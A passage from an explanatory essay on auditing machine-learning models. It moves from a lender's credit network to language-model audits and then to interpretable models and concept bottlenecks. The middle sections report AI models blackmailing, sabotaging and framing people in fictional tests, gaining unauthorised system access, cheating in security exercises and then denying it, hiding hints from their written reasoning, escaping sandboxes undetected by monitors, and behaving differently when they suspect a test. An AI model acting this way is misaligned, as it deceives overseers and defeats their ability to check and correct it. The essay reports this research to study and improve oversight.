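Trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to confidential inspection than to publication, because a regulator can examine the weights without passing them to competitors. It is an even weaker objection to a zero-knowledge proof. Privacy objections are harder to answer, because an inspector who checks labels has to read real people's loan files.

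Another option is hardware that signs a statement of which program it ran. This adds much less overhead than a cryptographic proof, but Song objects that verifiers must then trust the chip maker, the firmware and the hardware's protection against leaks. The *AViD Workshop 2026*, on assuring AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights, discussed such hardware alongside zero-knowledge proofs, formal verification and recomputing parts of the work.

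For an ordinary lender, combining commitments with random inspections would probably give the best value. Committing to its data, weights and decision log costs the lender almost nothing. Each year, a regulator could confidentially open a few of those commitments at random and pay an expert to read the label definition and check some files by hand. The lender would not know in advance which commitments the regulator would open, and could not change the records after committing to them.

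## Does the training objective show what a language model will pursue?

The lender's network can only output a default risk, so a regulator who has checked the label and the threshold knows what the lender uses it for. A language model can write letters, search files and operate other software, and it could get the same training scores with many different aims. Its learned objective is what it tends to pursue after training, where "pursue" means only that its outputs keep leading towards the same result in many different situations.

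Suppose the lender adds an agent, a language model that can use software, to collect applicants' documents. During training, the agent gets a reward *R* of 1 if an automatic checker accepts a file as complete and 0 otherwise. Training maximises *J*, the average of *R* over 10,000 practice cases. The agent might learn the objective of getting the right documents from the applicant, or that of getting the checker to accept the file. If every practice applicant had all the documents, an agent with either objective could reach *J* = 1 by asking for them.

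When the lender deploys the agent, one applicant in 50 has no payslip. An agent with the first objective reports the gap, while an agent with the second might fill in a plausible salary. If it did so every time, it would invent 200 salaries for every 10,000 applicants. The regulator could not tell from a valid proof of training which of the two agents the lender had.

### What each stage of training adds

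Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the computer adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, using the same kind of −ln *p* penalty that the lender used. In fine-tuning, it does the same with a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

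For many tasks the scorer is a preference model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A developer that fully discloses such a training objective is therefore disclosing another opaque model. The preference model can also be wrong. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried using one to pick good training examples for Claude, Anthropic's language model, but it worked worse than asking a language model whether the assistant in each example had misbehaved. They think the preference model was a poor judge of proper conduct in the situations they studied.

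Those situations were fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was that the safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model had to act through software, it therefore fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. When they gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more.

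Pretraining also gives a model many traits that its developers didn't specify. Anthropic argues that human-like behaviour tends to appear in an assistant by default, so developers mostly don't have to instil it.

The stages of training interact, so an auditor who checks only one can draw the wrong conclusion. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trained models on documents discussing how an AI should behave. Two models that received identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on those documents. The prompts used in training also affect what a model learns. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "inoculation prompting", in which researchers train a model on examples of cheating but change the prompts to request it. The model then doesn't learn to cheat when nobody asks. An auditor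 who saw the answers without the prompts would probably have predicted that it would.

Narrow training can also have broad effects. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, explains in an interview by Qureshi (2026) how training a model on one bad behaviour can lead to unrelated kinds of misconduct. OpenAI traced part of this effect to features inside the network that resemble a "misaligned persona". The misconduct increased when researchers strengthened one of these features and decreased when they weakened it. A little more fine-tuning, even on unrelated material, could reverse the effect.

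### Audits of models with a planted objective

If an auditor can't tell from the training records what a model pursues, they can study the model itself. To test how well this works, researchers deliberately give a model an objective and ask others to identify it.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim. They invented 52 flaws in the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. They trained the model on made-up documents that described these flaws as established facts, and then trained it to exploit all but five of them. The resulting model also exploited the other five, although it had seen no examples of this. That suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward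 models, whatever their flaws, rather than 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour in conversation, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. In follow-up work, the researchers found that the model didn't reveal the objective when it wrote as the assistant, but could reveal it when they had it write the user's side of the conversation.

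This supports giving auditors more than query access, but only one team was limited to queries, so we can't tell how much the access mattered. The planted objective was also unusually easy to trace because the training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. An objective that arises by accident may have no such documents. For example, an agent that had learned to satisfy the lender's checker would have been trained on 10,000 ordinary loan files.

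Automated auditors had more difficulty with the same model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that an AI agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then built *AuditBench*, a larger test with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their auditing agent did best with tools that only queried the model, which complicates the lesson from the four teams. It also found behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from demonstrations.

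More recently, researchers have looked for the answer inside the network. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. Auditing agents with this tool were better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to that model's training data. But training rewards descriptions for how well the activity can be rebuilt from them, and does not directly require them to be true or readable. A description is therefore a lead to check, as a LIME explanation is for a developer, and the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods.

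Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also tested methods of "unlearning", which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer could therefore prove that it had trained a model to forget a subject, and show that the model failed questions on it, even though the model still contained the knowledge.

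### Do taught values carry over?

Developers also write down the values they want a model to have. Anthropic's "constitution", for example, sets out how Claude should act and why. Publishing it lets outsiders criticise the aim, but they also need to know whether training on it changes what the model does in situations the training didn't cover.

Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of teaching these values to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three fictional scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

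| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar temptations, with the assistant behaving well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with the assistant also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

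The examples in the last row put the user in the dilemma and had the assistant give advice. They were quite unlike the test, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on near copies of it. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. Training on near copies improved the test scores but did little for behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

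A low score is hard for an outside verifier to interpret without the training data, because its meaning depends on whether the developer trained on something like the test. The relevant data can also be a tiny share of the total. If a developer pretrained a model on 10 trillion tokens, the 3 million tokens of advice would be 0.00003% of them, and no summary of the main data sources would mention the advice.

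In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Across these experimental models, the ones that gave better answers to open questions about values also tended to blackmail less. This is some evidence that a model's statements about its values can predict its conduct. But the models differed mainly in how much of the same kind of training they had received, which could have improved both their answers and their conduct. The correlation might not hold for a model trained only to give good answers.

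Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a more pessimistic assessment from the same company. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalizes, and their own failed attempts are examples of the problem Lindsey describes. They also acknowledge that they ran most experiments on smaller models, tested a finite set of scenarios, and don't fully understand why their methods work, which leaves room for his view.

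Lindsey's statement is a judgement in a post about research priorities and gives no failure rate, but he had more evidence to draw on. Anthropic had applied the new methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and in July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another during a British government test, to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they make it hard to treat a good result on fictional blackmail as evidence about conduct in general.

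A model can do all of this without a secret plan. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic's view of misconduct by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. The agent that invents payslips would fit the same description, but its lack of a hidden goal would not help the applicants.

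### Can a model's own account be trusted?

A language model's own account of what it is pursuing may be unreliable, although asking for one is the simplest check. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of text within set rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that each model broke the rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of 475 runs, for instance by searching the web for answers. When asked about it afterwards, the models called this wrong less than half the time. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done.

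Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a better source than an explanation given afterwards, because the model produces it while working and often uses it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model chose A only when given the hint, the hint had very probably changed its answer. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

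Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A second experiment used reinforcement learning in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose the rewarded answer on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. An auditor who read only the reasoning would usually have seen arguments for wrong answers and no sign of the hint that led to them.

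However, a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. On a hard task it may need to write out its steps, which would give a reader a better chance of seeing what it was doing. This safeguard is weaker with newer models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's December 2026 findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

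A model's reasoning can still reveal what its final output leaves out. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum post on Anthropic's own tests, describes one in which models could continue an attempt to compromise research. When they did, the output didn't match the reasoning in 65% of cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. That is a bad result for anyone relying on the output, but the testers could detect the mismatch only because the reasoning revealed more.

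A monitor that reads only a model's actions can also miss misconduct. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed computing environment, while a monitor checked what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to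 hide or takes long reasoning.

### Models that suspect a test

An auditor who trusts neither the training records nor the model's own account can still test the model's behaviour. The sampling calculations for the lender's network assumed that it treats a test file exactly like a real one, which is true because nothing in the file marks it as a test. But a language model responds to the whole situation, and test scenarios often look artificial, so it may behave differently when tested.

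In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests of the lender's document agent and finds no invented payslips. If the tests resemble real use, she can be 95% confident that the agent invents them in less than about 0.3% of similar cases. But if the agent's reasoning mentioned in 960 of those runs that it might be in a test, the result is weaker evidence, because an agent that suspects a test might behave better. Only the other 40 runs then show how the agent behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and zero failures in 40 runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 7%. The true rate could be even higher, because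 those 40 runs are not a random sample of real work.

A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and it might behave the same either way. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2's good conduct was an act, but it does mean that the auditor needs separate evidence that suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior. The model's written reasoning can't fully provide that evidence, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to represent a situation internally as a test without saying so in writing.

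One way to get such evidence is to reduce the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can find a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to awareness of a test, subtract it while the model runs, and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, in which simple steering of this kind worked better than more complex methods. If misconduct rises when the suspicion falls, the ordinary tests underestimated it. If nothing changes, the auditor has some reassurance, provided that the steering removed the suspicion and didn't disturb much else. She can't use this method if the company only lets her query the model, because steering requires access to its internal activity.

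## When can a simple model replace a black box?

Language models are hard to audit partly because they can do so many things. Our lender has a much narrower task, which is to produce one number for each loan file in a table, so it may not need an opaque model. Rudin argues that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one does the job equally well.

### Rudin's argument

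Rudin argues that an explanation is completely faithful only if it could replace the model. If an explanation matches the model for 90% of people, the other 10% get a false account, and nobody knows who they are. Even an explanation that reproduces nearly every output may use different inputs than the model does. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a formula that handled those two crudely could give weight to race even if COMPAS ignored it.

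This is too strong a claim about all explanations, since some answer a narrower question exactly, but a weaker version has better support. Günther and colleagues started from the conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for everybody only if it is already simple, and they proved one version of it. But "simple" there can mean that the score never changes too fast, and a network with 775,500 unreadable weights could meet that condition.

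Rudin's next premise is that readable models often lose no accuracy, at least on tables whose columns mean something to people. Her best-known example is a list of rules that a computer learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- He is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
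- The person has more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everybody else. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A defendant could check in a minute which rule applied to him, and would see that sex matters for the youngest group. Short models also reduce clerical errors. If staff enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

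The COMPAS comparison is weak evidence about deep networks, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The comparison shows only that keeping the model secret didn't make it more accurate. Her credit example is closer to our lender's problem. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and she says the two kinds of model performed equally well on FICO's data. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly.

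She concludes from these premises that whoever wants the opaque model should bear the burden of proof. She suggests a rule against using one for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. She expects resistance because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but hardly anybody would pay for three rules they could copy down.

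### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation for her second premise is that a data set usually allows many good models. Suppose the lender's best possible network has an average penalty of 0.200 on the training loans, and the lender would accept any model within 0.004 of that. The acceptable models form the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. In symbols, a model *h* belongs to the set if

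*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(best) + θ,

where *L* is the average penalty and θ is the tolerance, here 0.004. This is the same multiplicity that let ten equally accurate networks disagree about our applicant.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out when such a set should contain a simple model. They call the share of all candidate models that belong to the set the Rashomon ratio. Imagine 100,000 candidates, of which 526 are simple, and suppose that the simple ones are scattered among the rest at random. If 1% of all candidates are good, the chance that every simple one is bad is about

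0.99⁵²⁶ ≈ 0.005,

so a good simple model almost certainly exists. If only one candidate in 100,000 is good, the chance that it is one of the simple ones is about 0.5%.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. Their more realistic version assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its penalty only slightly. A wide enough Rashomon set must then include a simple model, because it contains a complex model whose simple neighbour is also in the set.

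A lender can't list every possible network to measure what share of them predict nearly as well as the best one. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods, such as logistic regression, a neural network and boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones). If they all do about equally well, the Rashomon set, the group of models with near-best accuracy, is probably large, and a search for a readable model is worth the effort. This is a sensible first step, but running these methods is already part of that search. Logistic regression is fairly readable, so if it does as well as the network, the lender has found its simple model.

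### A score made of curves

An additive model offers more flexibility than a few rules. For each input the computer learns a curve, which turns the applicant's value into points, and the score is the sum of the points:

ℓ = *b* + *c*₁(*x*₁) + *c*₂(*x*₂) + … + *c_d*(*x_d*).

Here *b* is a fixed starting value, *c*₁ is the curve for the first input, and ℓ is the log-odds of default. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used version from Microsoft Research, builds the curves from boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes its explanations of single predictions as exact, since they are simply the terms of the sum. Our applicant's score might look like this:

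| Input | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −3.00 |
| Debts | $31,000 | +0.70 |
| Oldest account | 2 years | +0.40 |
| Income | $52,000 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | None | −0.10 |
| Total | | −2.20 |

A total of −2.20 means a default risk of 0.10, which is above the lender's threshold of 0.09, so the lender refuses her. To get below the threshold, she needs a total under −2.31, about 0.11 points lower. If the debt curve gives +0.31 points at $23,000 and is a straight line from there to $31,000, paying off about $2,400 would be enough. She can also see how the lender would treat somebody with half her debts, which she could not learn from her SHAP values.

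However, an additive model can't represent every pattern. In the two-input model *f*, for example, a missed payment adds 1 to the risk score of people with low incomes and nothing to the score of others. In an additive model, it must add the same amount for everyone. An additive model can still copy *f*'s decisions by giving 0.3 points for a low income and 0.3 for a missed payment, then refusing anyone who scores above 0.5. It can't copy the decisions of the absurd model *g*, which refused people with both problems or neither, so an applicant who knew that the lender's model was additive could rule *g* out.

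Developers often add terms for pairs of inputs, and people can read each term as a coloured map. A few maps are manageable, but 50 inputs make 1,225 pairs, and nobody could understand a model that used them all.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The strongest case for reading a model before using it comes from a medical project of the 1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

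A separate system trained on the same data produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive.

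The team could have corrected the network's treatment of asthma, but nobody could tell what similar patterns it had learned. The team therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with some pairwise terms on data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque combination of many decision trees. The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, but this time doctors could see all three in the graphs. They could delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk, without changing the rest of the model. Removing asthma from the data before training might have been worse, since the model could then have linked the same misleadingly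 low risk to something correlated with asthma, such as a medicine.

Ordinary testing could not detect the error, because asthma also predicted survival in the held-out data. A doctor who already suspected the problem could have found it in a neural network by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and running the record again. The graphs helped reveal problems nobody had thought of, but only because the readers knew enough medicine to see that the patterns were odd.

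### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin made her claim about accuracy before the latest neural networks for tables appeared, so it needs rechecking. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks well. They rate methods on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that a method beats its rival on a given task. When TabArena launched, the best neural networks had caught up with boosted trees when researchers tuned both and combined several versions of each.

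By October 2026, pretrained networks had moved well ahead. Their developers train them on many other tables, often artificial ones, and users then supply their own examples alongside the case to predict. The ratings below come from *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one such network. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each task was than the listed method's, a measure defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026).

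| Method | Rating, 38 classification tasks | Rating, 13 regression tasks | Best method's error was lower by (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7% |
| RealMLP, an ordinary neural network | 1,464 | 1,670 | 17.7% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3% |
| EBM, an additive model | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1% |

Predicting default is a classification task because the answer is a category, whereas regression predicts a quantity, such as a price. On classification, the ratings imply that LightGBM (boosted trees) beats the EBM (an additive model) on about two tasks in three, and that Kumo-Tabular (a pretrained network) beats the EBM on about 97%. But narrow wins count as much as wide ones in these ratings. The last column suggests, very roughly, that LightGBM's error is 3% lower than the EBM's and Kumo-Tabular's is 17% lower. If error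 means one minus AUC, then when the EBM has an AUC of 0.800, LightGBM would have about 0.807 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.835.

So Rudin's claim still roughly holds against boosted trees on classification, but no longer against the best neural networks. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) also found that the pretrained network TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 credit-default data sets. A lender that adopted such a network would take on another kind of opacity, since *TabAbax* warns that mislabelled examples can silently worsen its predictions.

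*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Rudin's. In its experiments, an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, and curves extracted from the opaque model predicted almost as well as the model itself. It therefore recommends keeping the opaque model and publishing the curves. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know the general trends, but our applicant needs the reasons for her own score, and the curves leave out the part of the model that isn't additive.

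A simple model that is slightly less accurate on familiar data may also lose less accuracy when conditions change. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built an additive model with pairwise terms that ranked 7th of 32 methods on classification and 11th of 29 on regression, across 300 data sets. They then trained models on regression data sets with regions removed and tested them on those regions. The additive model's performance fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 data sets they compared. The median advantage was about 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The mean was 0.25, but two data sets account for most of it. The additive model also uses every pair of inputs, so few people could read the version that did well here.

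### Do readable models help people notice errors?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who use a model are better at catching its mistakes when they can read it. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's inputs and weights, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight, but the researchers made both versions predict the same prices, so only the presentation differed.

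For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, so that model was more interpretable in the sense Lipton calls simulatability. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did.

The test of error detection used odd apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model gave too much weight to the extra bathrooms and greatly overestimated the price. People who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting this mistake than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. When a later experiment drew attention to the unusual features, the disadvantage largely disappeared.

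This result is a good reason not to assume that a loan officer who can read a model will overrule it when she should. It is weaker evidence against the pneumonia doctors' review, because the participants were mostly amateurs judging one apartment at a time, while the doctors knew the subject well and examined the whole model before anyone used it. A lender could apply both results by having experts review the model's curves in advance and giving loan officers a warning about unusual files instead of a page of weights.

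### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a readable model, Smart Check, meant to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation for errors or fraud. Earlier Dutch systems had failed badly at this task. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe Smart Check in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, based on city documents and versions of the model that the city shared.

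The city chose an EBM with 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. It left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. In bias tests, the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, and the difference shrank in tests on old cases.

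In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on new applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and would have led to more investigations. The city ended the project that November.

Readable curves could not have shown this in advance because the gap between groups also depends on facts outside the model, as it did with the American health score. There were only three months of applications, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The labels were also weak, since they recorded the outcomes of investigations that officials had chosen to open. The pilot did find the problem, because the city had decided beforehand what to measure and was willing to stop.

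Amsterdam's openness also allowed a more basic objection, which no choice of model could have answered. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed scoring applicants for suspicion at all.

### Where the argument holds

Rudin's case for simple models is strongest for tables whose columns are meaningful to the people judging the model, such as debts and income rather than an unexplained blend like "feature 17". The outcome must also depend mostly on single inputs and a few pairs of inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when combinations of many inputs dominate. In images and text, a single pixel or word means little alone, so developers have to build readable parts into a large network instead.

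The lender must also be able to find the simple model at reasonable cost. Searching for the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem. The program behind the arrest rules minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

so with λ = 0.01 it adds a rule only if this removes at least one percentage point of error. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but the program proves that it can skip most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Rudin says that similar software finds the best point-scoring systems within minutes for a moderate number of inputs. Preparing good inputs takes longer and needs people who know the field. She considers that cheap compared with a flawed high-stakes model, though many organisations don't employ anyone who can do it.

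Our lender meets these conditions fairly well. It could fit an additive model and its network to the same 200,000 loans and compare them on loans not used to train either. If the two performed equally well, the lender would have little justification for keeping the network. If the network did better by as much as the pretrained networks now do on average, Rudin's stricter rule would not apply, but her milder one would still require the lender to publish the difference in performance. A regulator could then ask how many bad loans and wrongful refusals the network prevents.

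## Can large networks be built to be traced and controlled?

A few curves can't replace a network that processes images or text, but developers can change how the network computes. Some route part of the calculation through named quantities, and others build in a rule that every output must satisfy.

### Named concepts between input and output

Suppose the lender starts asking applicants for a year of bank statements and trains a network to read them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a way to make such a network partly readable. A large network *g* turns the input *x* into values for a list of named concepts. A second model *f*, usually much smaller, then computes the output from those values alone:

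*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

To train this model, the lender needs to know the true concepts in its old examples as well as the outcomes, so its staff might mark whether each past borrower had a steady income. With three concepts, *f* could be a weighted sum that gives the log-odds of default:

ℓ = −2.87 + 0.90*ĉ*₁ + 0.70*ĉ*₂ − 0.60*ĉ*₃.

Our applicant is a freelancer whose clients pay her every quarter, and the network misreads this as unsteady income.

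| Concept | Network's value | Effect on ℓ | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts | 0.8 | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| Missed rent | 0.1 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Steady income | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| Starting value | | −2.87 | −2.87 |
| Total | | −2.20 | −2.68 |

A loan officer who knows how freelancers get paid can change the 0.2 to 1, whereas nobody would know which numbers to change in an ordinary network. The change lowers the estimated default risk from 0.10 to 0.06, below the threshold of 0.09, so the applicant gets the loan.

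Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-rays. Their bottleneck models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs. The best models had a typical error of 0.418, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. When the researchers replaced the model's values for two concepts with the true ones, the error fell to about 0.3. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. But when the researchers gave each species a different kind of background in testing than in training, the bottleneck models got about 48% wrong and the ordinary network about 63%. This result is encouraging for problems like the X-ray markers, but it depends on choosing concepts that don't share the same flaw.

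### Concepts that carry more than their names

Koh and colleagues also trained both parts of a model together, to minimise

error in the output + λ × error in the concepts.

When λ was only 0.01, correcting the concepts on X-rays made the predictions slightly worse. The second part of the model depended on information in the concept values other than the concepts themselves.

Researchers call this leakage. Suppose two applicants both have steady incomes, and the lender's network scores "steady income" at 0.97 for the one from a rich district and 0.93 for the one from a poor district. Anyone reading the scores would take both to mean "steady", but *f* can learn to treat the two numbers differently. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the distinction between a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, and a minimal one, which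 contains nothing else. Training on concept labels rewards sufficiency but doesn't ensure minimality.

Leakage can happen even if the developer trains the concepts without reference to the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then used its outputs to predict whether digits were odd or even, in data that contained no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both concepts was always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The network's estimated probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it reveals something about the shape of even those images that are clearly not 4s.

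Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage for each concept *i* as

max(0, [I(*ĉᵢ*; *y*) − I(*cᵢ*; *y*)] / H(*y*)),

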